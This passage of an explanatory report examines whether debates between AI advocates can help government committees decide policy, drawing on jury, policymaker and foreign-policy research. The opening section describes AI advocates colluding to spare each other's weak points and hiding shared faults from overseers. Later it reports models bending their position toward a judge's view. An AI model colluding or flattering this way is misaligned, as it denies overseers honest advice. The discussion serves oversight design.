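
Advocates could also go easy on each other without exchanging secret messages. If each has learned that attacking the other's data provokes the same attack in return, both may stop, and the members will hear a polite dispute about minor points.

Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on AI safety, argued in 2022 that people are too quick to assume that highly capable AI systems would collude. He thinks collusion is fragile and that whoever sets up the systems can make it harder by using systems with different training and aims, limiting what they tell each other and remember, and rewarding any system that exposes another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, argued the same year that such arrangements would stop working once the systems were intelligent enough, because each could predict what the others would do by reasoning about how they work,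 and all of them could act together without communicating.

A single public hearing would meet several of Drexler's conditions, especially if the moderator uses fresh copies of the models with no memory of earlier hearings. He also relies on the models being diverse, which is harder to ensure. Models that reason alike should be better at predicting each other, which could help them collude, although making the same mistakes isn't itself collusion. If Kim and Goel are right that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, diversity may become harder to achieve just as Yudkowsky's worry becomes more realistic.

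When neither advocate mentions that the storm records stop in 1990, the members can't tell whether the advocates are cooperating or both missed the problem. The moderator could investigate by planting a fault in a practice analysis. If an advocate reports the fault when it works alone but not when it faces its usual opponent, something about the debate is stopping it from reporting the fault.

### When one advocate is stronger

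Models from different vendors also vary in how well they argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates among four models on 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates. All the models had to argue both sides, so o3 didn't win merely by getting the easier answers.

Suppose members pick the right answer 70% of the time when the advocates are equal, and a stronger advocate wins 70% of the time when neither answer has an advantage. If each advantage multiplies the odds of winning, members will be right 84% of the time when the stronger advocate has the right answer, but only 50% of the time when the weaker one does. The average of the two is still 67%, so a ministry that looked only at average accuracy might not notice the drop to 50%.

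Holding the debate before two separate panels, with the advocates swapping sides for the second, can help show whether an answer won only because its advocate argued better. In half of all cases, the same answer will win both times, and that answer will be right 84% of the time. In the other half, the same advocate will win from both sides, so the committee will learn who argues better but not whether to build the barrier.

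The more persuasive model may not be the better informed one. Research described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that additional training and prompting made models more persuasive but less accurate. A vendor that prepares its model to win hearings could make its advice worse.

An advocate's own beliefs may also matter. Carro and colleagues treated a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. However, the judge was another AI model, which picked the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often with those opinions however well they argued. When a different AI judge compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it rated the ones that went against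 their beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

If the effect is real, it usually helps the committee, since capable models are more often right than wrong. It does harm when both advocates share a false belief. Suppose both think the barrier will pay for itself, and it won't. The advocate for "no" is then arguing for the right answer without believing it, so the committee hears a weaker case for that answer. Hiring from two vendors prevents this only when the vendors' models hold different beliefs.

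The moderator could therefore ask each model for its answer before assigning sides. If the answers differ, each model can argue for the one it believes. If they match, the moderator should tell the members that neither model believed the opposing answer. The moderator should ask before telling the models anything about the committee, because when Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge who disagreed with it, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead of its own.

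## How jurors, politicians and civil servants weigh opposing experts

Courts have long asked people without technical training to decide between rival experts. A committee hearing an AI debate would have much the same task. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how people handle this task, often using mock juries, in which volunteers read or watch a trial and give a verdict.

### Whether jurors become more discerning or more distrustful

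In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing experts to help jurors recognize any that got in. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent most of her career testing whether they do, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

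An opposing expert is useful if jurors become better at telling sound research from flawed research. Suppose that without an opponent, jurors believe 70% of experts, whatever the quality of the research. If an opponent leads them to believe 80% of the sound experts and 30% of the flawed ones, they have become more discerning. If they instead believe 50% of each group, they have only become more distrustful, and when three quarters of experts are sound, the share they judge correctly falls from 60% to 50%.

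In a 2008 experiment, Lora Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of this expert's research and whether the prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who discussed the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the prosecution's expert had discussed its methods. Kovera explains that jurors took the disagreement as a sign that scientists didn't generally accept the research, and then doubted both experts.

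If committee members react the same way, the advocate for "no" could turn them against a sound flood analysis just by disputing it. They would then probably leave the existing defences as they are, whether or not the barrier was worth building.

In some later experiments, opposing experts and cross-examination did help jurors spot flawed research. Jurors recognised a study's flaws when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take them through each flaw and explain why it undermined the conclusion. A well-informed cross-examination helped them notice that a study had no control group, a comparison group that doesn't receive the treatment. Cross-examination didn't help them notice that a study had measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test was unreliable, perhaps because these flaws are harder to explain than a missing control group.

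In another experiment, 155 mock jurors read about a trial with flawed testimony on hair comparison. An opposing expert made them more likely to acquit, while instructions from the judge made no difference. Because the hair testimony was always flawed, the opposing expert could have increased acquittals either by helping jurors see the flaws or by making them distrust every expert.

Kovera and her colleagues found that judges and lawyers also had trouble telling flawed studies from sound ones. Judges were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Of the lawyers who read the same material, 95% said they would try to have the study excluded, and they questioned the sound version as often as the flawed ones. An AI advocate should be able to find such flaws more reliably than these lawyers did. But in the 2008 experiment, an opposing expert who addressed the research methods helped jurors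 no more than one who didn't.

### Penalties, checks and reasons

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used mathematics problems instead of trials, so they knew which answers were right. For each problem, two randomly chosen participants saw the correct answer and acted as experts. One earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew about these payments, but not which expert received which. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, and gained 50 cents for a right answer or lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

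In the simplest version, each expert just named an answer. In other versions, the experts could give reasons and reply to each other, or they paid a penalty for lying, or the experimenter might replace a false answer with the true one before reading it out. The table gives the listeners' estimated earnings in cents per problem. Listeners would earn nothing on average by pure guessing, and 50 cents per problem by getting every answer right.

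| What the listeners heard | Weaker at mathematics | Stronger at mathematics | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts naming answers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchanging reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Experts who pay $1 for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Experts whose false answers are corrected half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
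| Experts whose false answers are always corrected | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Hearing two experts name answers did not help listeners who were weaker at mathematics. When the experts also gave reasons, these listeners earned three times as much as they did alone. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger listeners, but their figures don't really support this. The stronger listeners still earned 7 cents more, just as they did without experts. That gap was no longer statistically significant only because the estimate was less precise.

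Hearing reasons helped listeners mainly on easy problems. On hard ones, they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the explanations were too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying. This is discouraging for a committee, which can settle easy disputes by itself but needs help with hard ones, such as how often severe storms will strike.

A $1 penalty for lying helped much more on hard problems, even though a successful liar could earn up to $5.50. But when a penalty makes both experts tell the truth, their answers agree and the listeners have no dispute to judge. Penalties also require someone who knows what is true, so a ministry could fairly fine a vendor for a quotation its model invented, but not for a forecast about 2060.

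In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competing experts told the truth more often than game theory predicts, so they may need less policing. Occasional checks may be risky, though. When the experimenter corrected false answers only half the time, listeners lost money on hard problems, perhaps because they trusted the uncorrected answers too much. Adding a $1 penalty to these checks raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents, but a $2 penalty raised them only to 14 cents. A larger penalty shouldn't work less well, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

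### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker compared adversarial trials, in which each side finds and presents its own evidence, with inquisitorial trials, in which a neutral official does this for both sides. In a 1972 experiment with Allan Lind, students judged an assault case, some of them after reading about similar cases that led them to expect guilt. This expectation affected their verdicts less when two people presented opposing sides than when one person presented all the facts.

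In a 1973 experiment, law students played investigators who had to pay for each fact they obtained. When most of the facts were against their client, adversarial investigators bought more facts than neutral ones did, in search of something helpful. The judge then saw a more even mix of facts than really existed. Dewatripont and Tirole expect this diligence from advocates, but it can mislead. If three quarters of the evidence is against the flood barrier, a hearing in which each advocate presents its best ten points will make the question look evenly balanced.

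People who took part in these experiments tended to consider adversarial procedure fairer. But in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker recommended it only for conflicts of interest, where the aim is a just division between the parties. For disputes about scientific truth, they preferred to let a neutral third party control both the investigation and the decision. On this view, debate would be better suited to choosing between a flood barrier and a hospital than to predicting how high the water will rise. However, their advice depends on the investigator being competent and honest, and a committee considers holding a debate because it can't tell whether its AI adviser is competent or honest.

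### Experts who testify together

Courts have also tried making expert testimony less of a contest. Australian courts and tribunals developed a method called concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The two sides' experts first meet and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about, then give evidence side by side. The judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and the experts can comment on each other's answers and question each other. Lawyers can also ask questions, but they no longer control the discussion.

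For the flood analysis, the advocates might accept 57 of the 60 steps in their joint statement, so the members could spend the whole hearing on the other three. But if both advocates had missed a fault in one of the steps, the statement would list that step as agreed and the members would probably never look at it.

Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal published an evaluation of concurrent evidence in 2005. In England, Hazel Genn reported in 2012 on a small pilot in the Manchester courts, and the Civil Justice Council reviewed wider use in 2016. The judges, lawyers and experts who had used the procedure were mostly positive. They found that it made the experts' opinions easier to compare and often saved time. But these evaluations relied mainly on participants' opinions and couldn't establish whether the decisions were right. The legal scholar Gary Edmond argued in 2009 that supporters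 of the procedure had an idealised picture of how scientists behave and little evidence that it worked.

### Politicians and civil servants reading evidence

Unlike jurors, legislators often have a public position on the question before they hear any evidence. In 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take part in an online experiment, and 954 did. Some saw invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with two schools, which worked out to 84% and 75%, and had to say which school did better. Others answered a similar question about road maintenance.

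About three quarters of the councillors answered correctly when the suppliers were labelled "A" and "B". When the labels were "public" and "private", accuracy depended heavily on the councillors' views on privatisation. Among those with the strongest views, 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures contradicted them. In a further experiment on medical rehabilitation, more evidence didn't help, and when the private provider did better, the gap grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. A sample of ordinary Danes misread the figures about as badly.

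These councillors had nobody to point out their mistake. In a debate, an opponent could do the division in front of them and show that 84% is more than 75%, which would be hard to keep denying. But asking politicians to explain themselves may not be enough. When Christensen and Moynihan required people to justify their reading of the evidence, voters became less biased, especially those with a strong interest in politics, but politicians were more resistant. They suspect that the job itself gets politicians used to holding their position against the evidence.

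Civil servants can be biased too. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Staff read a small table of results from either a skin cream trial or a minimum wage study. The numbers were the same in both, and shortcuts such as comparing raw counts led to the wrong answer. For example, suppose 220 of 300 patients who used a cream recovered, compared with 105 of 125 who didn't. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 73% for users and 84% for non-users.

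Staff answered the skin-cream question correctly 65% of the time, but the minimum-wage question only 45% of the time. Politics explains only part of this drop. Staff with extreme views on inequality were six or seven percentage points less accurate than neutral staff when the data contradicted their views. The minimum-wage question was also wordier, which may have lowered accuracy. Economists did better than others on both questions, but people who worked on poverty did not.

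Banuri and colleagues then tried discussion with 81 of the department's economists, who answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%, although the economists had already seen the question once. Discussion had no effect on another bias, the tendency to be swayed by a question's wording. In the main survey, 22% of staff chose a risky medical treatment when outcomes were described as lives saved, but 65% chose it when they were described as deaths. In a debate, each advocate could use the wording that suits its case, so members would at least hear both versions.

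Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far officials and researchers move when they see a new study. Suppose an official expects free school meals to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. Her new estimate should be 2 + *k* × (4 − 2), where *k* is the weight she gives the study:

*k* = *v*² / (*v*² + *s*²).

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the uncertainty in her own estimate, and *s* is the same for the study's estimate. If *v* is 2 points and the study is precise, with *s* at 1, *k* is 0.8 and she should move to 3.6. If *v* is the same but the study is imprecise, with *s* at 4, *k* is 0.2 and she should move only to 2.4.

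The participants paid too little attention to this difference, and they changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these habits could make people expect effects almost 10% larger than they should and set their margin of uncertainty 31% too narrow. If committee members share the preference for good news, the advocate who says the barrier will work starts with an advantage.

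Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the two groups, but only about 84 of their 400 respondents were policymakers, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. People paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size instead of a confidence interval. A moderator could therefore require an advocate to say how many storms its forecast is based on.

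Other experiments are more encouraging. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a test with 232 local elected officials in the United States. Strong evidence for a policy, from several large studies, raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while a single small study or an anecdote barely changed it. This shows that the officials responded to the quality of the evidence, but not that they reached the right view. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian mayors were willing to pay for research findings, changed their beliefs when they learned them, and valued larger studies more.

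Officials seem better at noticing a study's size than its design. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies. This resembles the jurors' trouble with missing control groups. Officials also give a lot of weight to local endorsement. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes have a total effect smaller than that. An AI advocate that could quote a well-known local engineer might therefore persuade officials with a weak argument.

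### Officials judging AI advice

Officials in these studies mostly judged figures or research summaries. Newer experiments give people advice from an AI system, usually without an opposing adviser. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, the cadets received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

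The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public changed theirs almost equally often, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues see these results as a sign that military education can teach people how far to trust AI.

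That may be true, but the cadets were also much better at the task, so they had less reason to change their answers. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public managed 52%, about the same as guessing. The researchers also set the accuracy of the advice independently of the label, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

Civil servants don't seem to defer to AI systems automatically. In an experiment, 1,345 of them showed no sign of following an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over a government algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgment. In a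 debate between AI advisers, one will usually agree with the official already, so she can follow its advice without reconsidering her view.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about municipal matters and then revised them after seeing recommendations. When two AI systems offered conflicting advice, participants gave some weight to each and kept about a third on their own first guess. Suppose a five-metre surge would flood 400 houses. A member first guesses 250, an honest advocate says 400 and a dishonest one says 100. If the member weights all three figures equally, the estimate stays at 250. If the dishonest advocate says 10 instead, the estimate falls to 220, so the dishonest advocate gains by exaggerating. A moderator can avoid this by asking members to choose between the two answers instead of producing their own figure.

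### How officials would compare with the participants in AI debate experiments

Officials would probably do about as well as ordinary participants on questions that don't divide the parties, and worse on questions that do. None of these studies had officials judge a full debate between AI advocates, so this prediction is based on comparisons from other tasks. Danish councillors misread figures about as badly as other Danes, judges missed the same flaws as jurors, and policymakers updated their beliefs much as researchers did. The 59% to 70% accuracy of the people who judged the science and COVID-19 debates is therefore a closer comparison for a committee than the 88% that Khan and colleagues reached with trained and selected judges who weren't defending a political position.

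Several things could make officials do better than this. Banuri and colleagues found that economists read the data more accurately, and many committees have economists on their staff. Valerie Hans, a legal scholar, wants courts to let jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during a trial, and committee members can already do all three. Officials also have to answer for their decisions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that over-reliance on automated advice seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But a legislator answers mainly to her party and voters, who may prefer loyalty to accuracy.

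The effect of debate is harder to predict on political questions. The COVID-19 study suggests that debate can correct people with strong false beliefs, but the Danish experiments suggest that politicians resist correction more than voters do. To test this, researchers could show the same recorded debates to councillors and ordinary citizens, with party labels on the two answers in half of the sessions.

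## Arranged disagreement in executive government

Presidents and ministers have long had to choose between advisers who know more than they do. The political scientist Alexander George studied how American presidents went wrong in such choices, mostly in decisions about war. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed a remedy called multiple advocacy. Departments already quarrel over policy, and he wanted presidents to stop suppressing these quarrels. Advisers with different views would argue in front of the president, who would then decide, and a neutral official would enforce the rules of debate.

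A debate between AI advisers is similar to George's arrangement, except that his advocates believe what they say. He expected to find them in different parts of the government, or outside it if necessary.

### The faults George wanted to cure

George identified nine ways advice to a president can fail, several of which involve too little disagreement. Advisers may agree too quickly on what the problem is, or nobody may be willing to argue for an unpopular option. Advisers may also settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, so he never learns what they disagreed about.

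In other cases, nobody checks the advice properly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the CIA officials who had planned the landing were also the main judges of whether it would work. A president may also depend on a single source of information. George notes that during the 1965 US intervention in the Dominican Republic, Washington didn't try to develop another source until it had already decided to send troops.

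Advisers sometimes fail to report a danger they all see. In November 1950, American forces were advancing through North Korea in scattered columns while Chinese troops gathered nearby. By one well-known account, President Truman's advisers were alarmed, but none of them urged him to change General MacArthur's orders. Later accounts dispute this. The Chinese had broken off contact for a while, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had become more optimistic by the time the advisers met on 21 November.

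A second AI adviser could help with some of these faults by arguing for the unpopular option or checking assumptions that only a plan's supporters have examined. It would do less to reduce dependence on a single source if both advisers worked from the same 200-page flood analysis.

### Equal resources, time and a neutral manager

George thought multiple advocacy would work only if no side had far more expertise, information, staff or influence with the president than the others. The advocates also needed enough time to argue properly, and the president or someone close to him had to oversee the process.

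He gave daily management to the president's national security adviser, whom he called the custodian. The custodian would make sure that every serious option had an advocate, and would help the weaker side. To stay neutral, the custodian shouldn't also advise the president on policy, defend it in public, look after the president's political power or carry out decisions.

George had seen what happened when one person combined these roles. In 1964, President Johnson was considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, intervened late in the process. In one account he was protecting Johnson's freedom to choose, and in others he opposed the fleet and had been waiting for the right time to act. Later writers disagree about his motive, and Johnson could hardly have been sure of it at the time.

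AI advocates would make the first two conditions easier to meet. A moderator can give both advocates the same model, documents and computing time, and each advocate can write a brief in minutes. But officials still need hours to read the briefs, and the moderator must be as neutral as George's custodian.

### Destler's reply

In *Comment*, the political scientist I. M. Destler (1972) doubted that the custodian would have enough power. He argued that proposals like George's define a role carefully but give little thought to how its holder will get the leverage to perform it. George had cited Robert Cutler's job managing President Eisenhower's National Security Council as an example of a well-defined role. Destler replied that Cutler seemed to have had much less influence than George's custodian would need.

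He also pointed out that the struggle over a policy continues after the president decides. Officials who lost the argument may have to carry out the decision, and Henry Kissinger complained that he spent considerable time making sure they did. A debate over the flood barrier would have the same limit if the agency that opposed it then had to build it.

Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, on another difficulty. A president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between advisers, and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake. An AI advocate has no pride to protect, but that advantage disappears if the finance ministry brings one model and the environment ministry another, because rejecting either model's advice would then mean rejecting a minister's.

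Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian* (1988), tested George's strategy on four decisions from the first two years of the Carter administration, which came close to following it. One was the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens found that the strategy's basic principles were sound but that it didn't produce a range of options when the advisers broadly agreed. In those cases, the custodian could improve the discussion by joining it, which George had wanted to forbid. Moens also thought the president should appoint advisers who differ.

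A moderator can have an AI model argue for an option that nobody in the government supports. This fills the gap that Moens found, but it relies on devil's advocacy, the practice of assigning someone to argue against the favoured option whatever they believe. George was sceptical of this practice.

### What the historical cases can show

In 1953 Eisenhower had to decide how to deal with the Soviet Union after Stalin's death. In Project Solarium, three teams spent about five weeks at the National War College, each preparing the best case for one strategy. The first team, under the diplomat George Kennan, argued for continuing to contain Soviet power. The second argued for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it. The third argued for pushing Soviet power back. The teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials on a single day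 in July. In October he approved a policy that kept containment, relied heavily on the nuclear threat and mostly gave up on pushing Soviet power back.

Solarium shows that a government can give assigned advocates equal resources and time and have its leader listen to them, but not that the debate changed Eisenhower's mind. He probably favoured containment already, and some historians think he used the exercise to persuade his colleagues. Even if he did, the losing side had a full hearing, which may have made the policy easier to carry out.

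The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of arranged disagreement succeeding. Many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike on the Soviet missiles. He stayed away from some of their meetings so that they would speak freely. One group wrote a paper arguing for an air strike and another wrote one arguing for a blockade, then the groups exchanged papers and criticised each other's arguments. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

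The Bay of Pigs is an unusually close comparison for the Cuban missile crisis, because Kennedy had many of the same advisers in both and the two were only eighteen months apart. George describes how two of his students compared the crises against a psychologist's rules for leading group discussions. They found that Kennedy had broken most of the rules in the first crisis and followed them in the second. But he also had more experience by then, and the students knew the outcome of both crises when they made the comparison.

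Later evidence makes the 1962 debate look less impressive. The advisers greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and didn't know that the troops had short-range nuclear weapons. Supporters and opponents of an invasion therefore relied on the same false assumptions. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and most of the advisers didn't know about it.

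George reports a similar problem in 1954, when Eisenhower was considering whether to rescue French forces at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. His advisers' debate was unusually vigorous and effective, but none of them had adequate analysis to support his position. AI advisers should do better at analysis, but if they have the same incomplete storm records, they can argue just as well and still miss the main danger.

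*Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1992 reanalysis of well-known foreign policy decisions, in which analysts who didn't know the hypothesis rated both the advice process and the outcome. Better processes tended to go with better outcomes, and a leader's willingness to accept dissent was among the features that best separated good decisions from bad ones. This is better evidence than one success story, but the analysts worked from published accounts, whose writers may have described the process more favorably when the decision turned out well.

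George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors. They also found that governments had applied multiple advocacy unevenly, which makes it hard to evaluate, and that devil's advocacy had helped somewhat despite serious practical difficulties.

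### When the advocates are chosen for their conclusions

In the mid-1970s, critics accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces, with some justification, since earlier forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been too low. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, examine the same intelligence as the agency's own analysts. The most important panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims. Its members were chosen because they were known to think the Soviet threat was worse than the agency believed.

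The panel concluded that it was worse. Several of its predictions later proved far too high. For example, it expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. When the panel found no evidence of a new way to detect submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already be using one. The panel's defenders reply that it exposed a real weakness in the agency's work, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did.

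This exercise broke George's rules in two ways. Well-known senior figures faced younger analysts who could not match them in debate, and no other team argued that the agency was overestimating the threat, so the result could move the official estimate only upward. Whoever chooses the advocates can settle much of the outcome in advance, as a ministry could by comparing a moderate flood analysis with the work of a single advocate arguing for a higher wall.

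### When dissent becomes a ritual

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War in 1964 and 1965. His objections were sincere, but his colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House official, later called this "domestication". Ball could feel that he had spoken up and his colleagues that they had listened, while the escalation went ahead. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey fared worse. According to an account cited in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months after he argued against bombing North Vietnam.

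Officials sometimes present options only for form's sake, putting a weak alternative on each side of the one they want so that the president seems to have a choice. Several writers whom George cites complained of such "straw man" options under President Nixon, whose system required departments to list alternatives. An AI model can produce any number of well-written straw man options.

Israel's military intelligence service failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, largely because it was convinced that Egypt wouldn't go to war without better long-range weapons. Afterwards it set up a small permanent unit to argue against the service's assessments. The unit is called *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can send their papers directly to senior decision-makers.

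This protects dissenters better than Ball's position did, because the service pays them to disagree. But the unit existed in October 2023, when the Hamas attack took Israel by surprise again. That failure shows that a permanent dissenter can't guarantee that leaders will give up a conviction they share. It doesn't prove that the unit is useless, because nobody can count the mistakes the unit may have prevented in fifty years.

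Routine dissent is easy to dismiss partly because it occurs whether or not a plan is flawed. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are seriously flawed. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so the chance of a flaw remains 20% after an objection. A sincere critic objects to 16 of the flawed plans and 8 of the sound ones. When this critic objects, the chance of a flaw rises to two in three, even before the minister has heard the reasons. The devil's advocate can help only by giving reasons that the minister is able to judge.

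More dissent also takes time, and a town that debates a flood barrier for five years goes without one in the meantime. Kelman and colleagues interviewed twenty heads of US federal agencies and similar bodies, ten of whom experts had nominated as outstanding. Both groups said they looked for diverse views, and the clearest difference was that the outstanding heads put more value on acting decisively. They suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as too much agreement, though twenty people's descriptions of their own habits can't establish this.

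### Experiments with human dissenters

People often go along with a group even when it is plainly wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiment, many participants misjudged the length of a line after everyone else had given the same wrong answer. Brookings (2013) describes bringing in minority voices as the basic remedy. Rank makes the problem worse. In a study of military crews that Kelman and colleagues cite, crews were less likely to accept a correct answer from a junior member.

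A good chair can help a group reach the right answer. In a 1952 experiment where only one member of each group knew the answer, 76% of groups got it right when the leader encouraged everyone to speak, compared with 36% when the leader was inactive. This supports George's view that the person who manages a debate matters as much as the advocates do.

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways of running a discussion among business students, who worked in groups to recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups looked for a consensus. In others, half of the group proposed a plan and the other half only criticised it, which is called devil's advocacy. In the remaining groups, the other half had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, which is called dialectical inquiry. Judges rated the recommendations from both kinds of debate above those from the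 consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were happier with the result and more willing to work together again.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of many such experiments in 1990. His baseline was advice from a single expert, which resembles an official consulting one chatbot. Adding a devil's advocate led to better decisions than the expert's advice alone, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. This fits the more recent finding that one critique gives an AI judge most of the benefit of a full debate. Both findings suggest that a ministry should first have someone attack the plan, and ask for a complete rival plan only if the attack succeeds. But most of the experiments Schwenk combined used students and business cases, and the quality of a recommendation was usually a matter of opinion.

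Charlan Nemeth and colleagues studied in 2001 whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Groups discussed a problem with a member who either really disagreed or had been told to play devil's advocate. People produced more original ideas with a sincere dissenter than with a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. The researchers also found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more support for the view they already held.

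One explanation is that a sincere dissenter seems to have a reason worth understanding, while people can treat an assigned one as playing a part. However, the researchers counted thoughts and ideas, not correct decisions. Sincerity should matter less when the group can check the objection. If an advocate points out that the storm records stop in 1990, members can check the records, whatever the advocate believes. Sincerity matters more for a claim such as "the damage estimate looks too high", where an experienced engineer's conviction is part of the evidence.

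### Experiments with AI dissenters

In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had a language model argue against another AI system's recommendation while groups of people decided whether to follow it. This showed some promise in helping groups rely on the recommendation when it was sound. A critic of the flood analysis would play a similar role.

In a larger trial, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into groups of three, making 138 groups. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member saw only six of each candidate's ten ratings, and those six made a different candidate look best to each member. The group could therefore identify the best candidate only by sharing what they knew.

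In two thirds of the groups, an AI system followed the chat and stepped in when it judged it would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate by suggesting another candidate when a consensus was forming too quickly. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately.

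Without the AI system, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the correct candidate. With it, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether it wrote publicly or privately. The difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

The trial can't separate the effect of devil's advocacy from those of the summaries and the encouragement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the AI system were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from lone dissenters joining two members who were already right. The increase in agreement is a little odd, because the package was designed partly to stop people from agreeing too soon. Members may have agreed later and for better reasons, but the same push towards unanimity could do harm where most of the group is wrong.

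Córdova and colleagues point out that their participants were strangers and that the task had a right answer. They also cite an earlier trial in which an AI facilitator got groups to share more information without reliably making them more accurate. A cabinet is a harder setting because its members know each other and some have power over the others' careers.

### AI dissent in groups with unequal power

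A Korean team studied groups of this kind in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one. About every eight messages, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to whatever the majority seemed to favour.

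With the AI dissenter, people were more satisfied with the decision. On a seven-point scale, the juniors' average rose from 4.08 to 4.96 and the seniors' from 5.72 to 6.19. Juniors also felt slightly safer speaking up, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Schweiger and his colleagues found the opposite, as their groups were less satisfied after arguing. Perhaps an AI dissenter spares people the unpleasantness of attacking a colleague. It may also have been easier to ignore, and people don't mind a challenge that doesn't affect the decision. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions improved.

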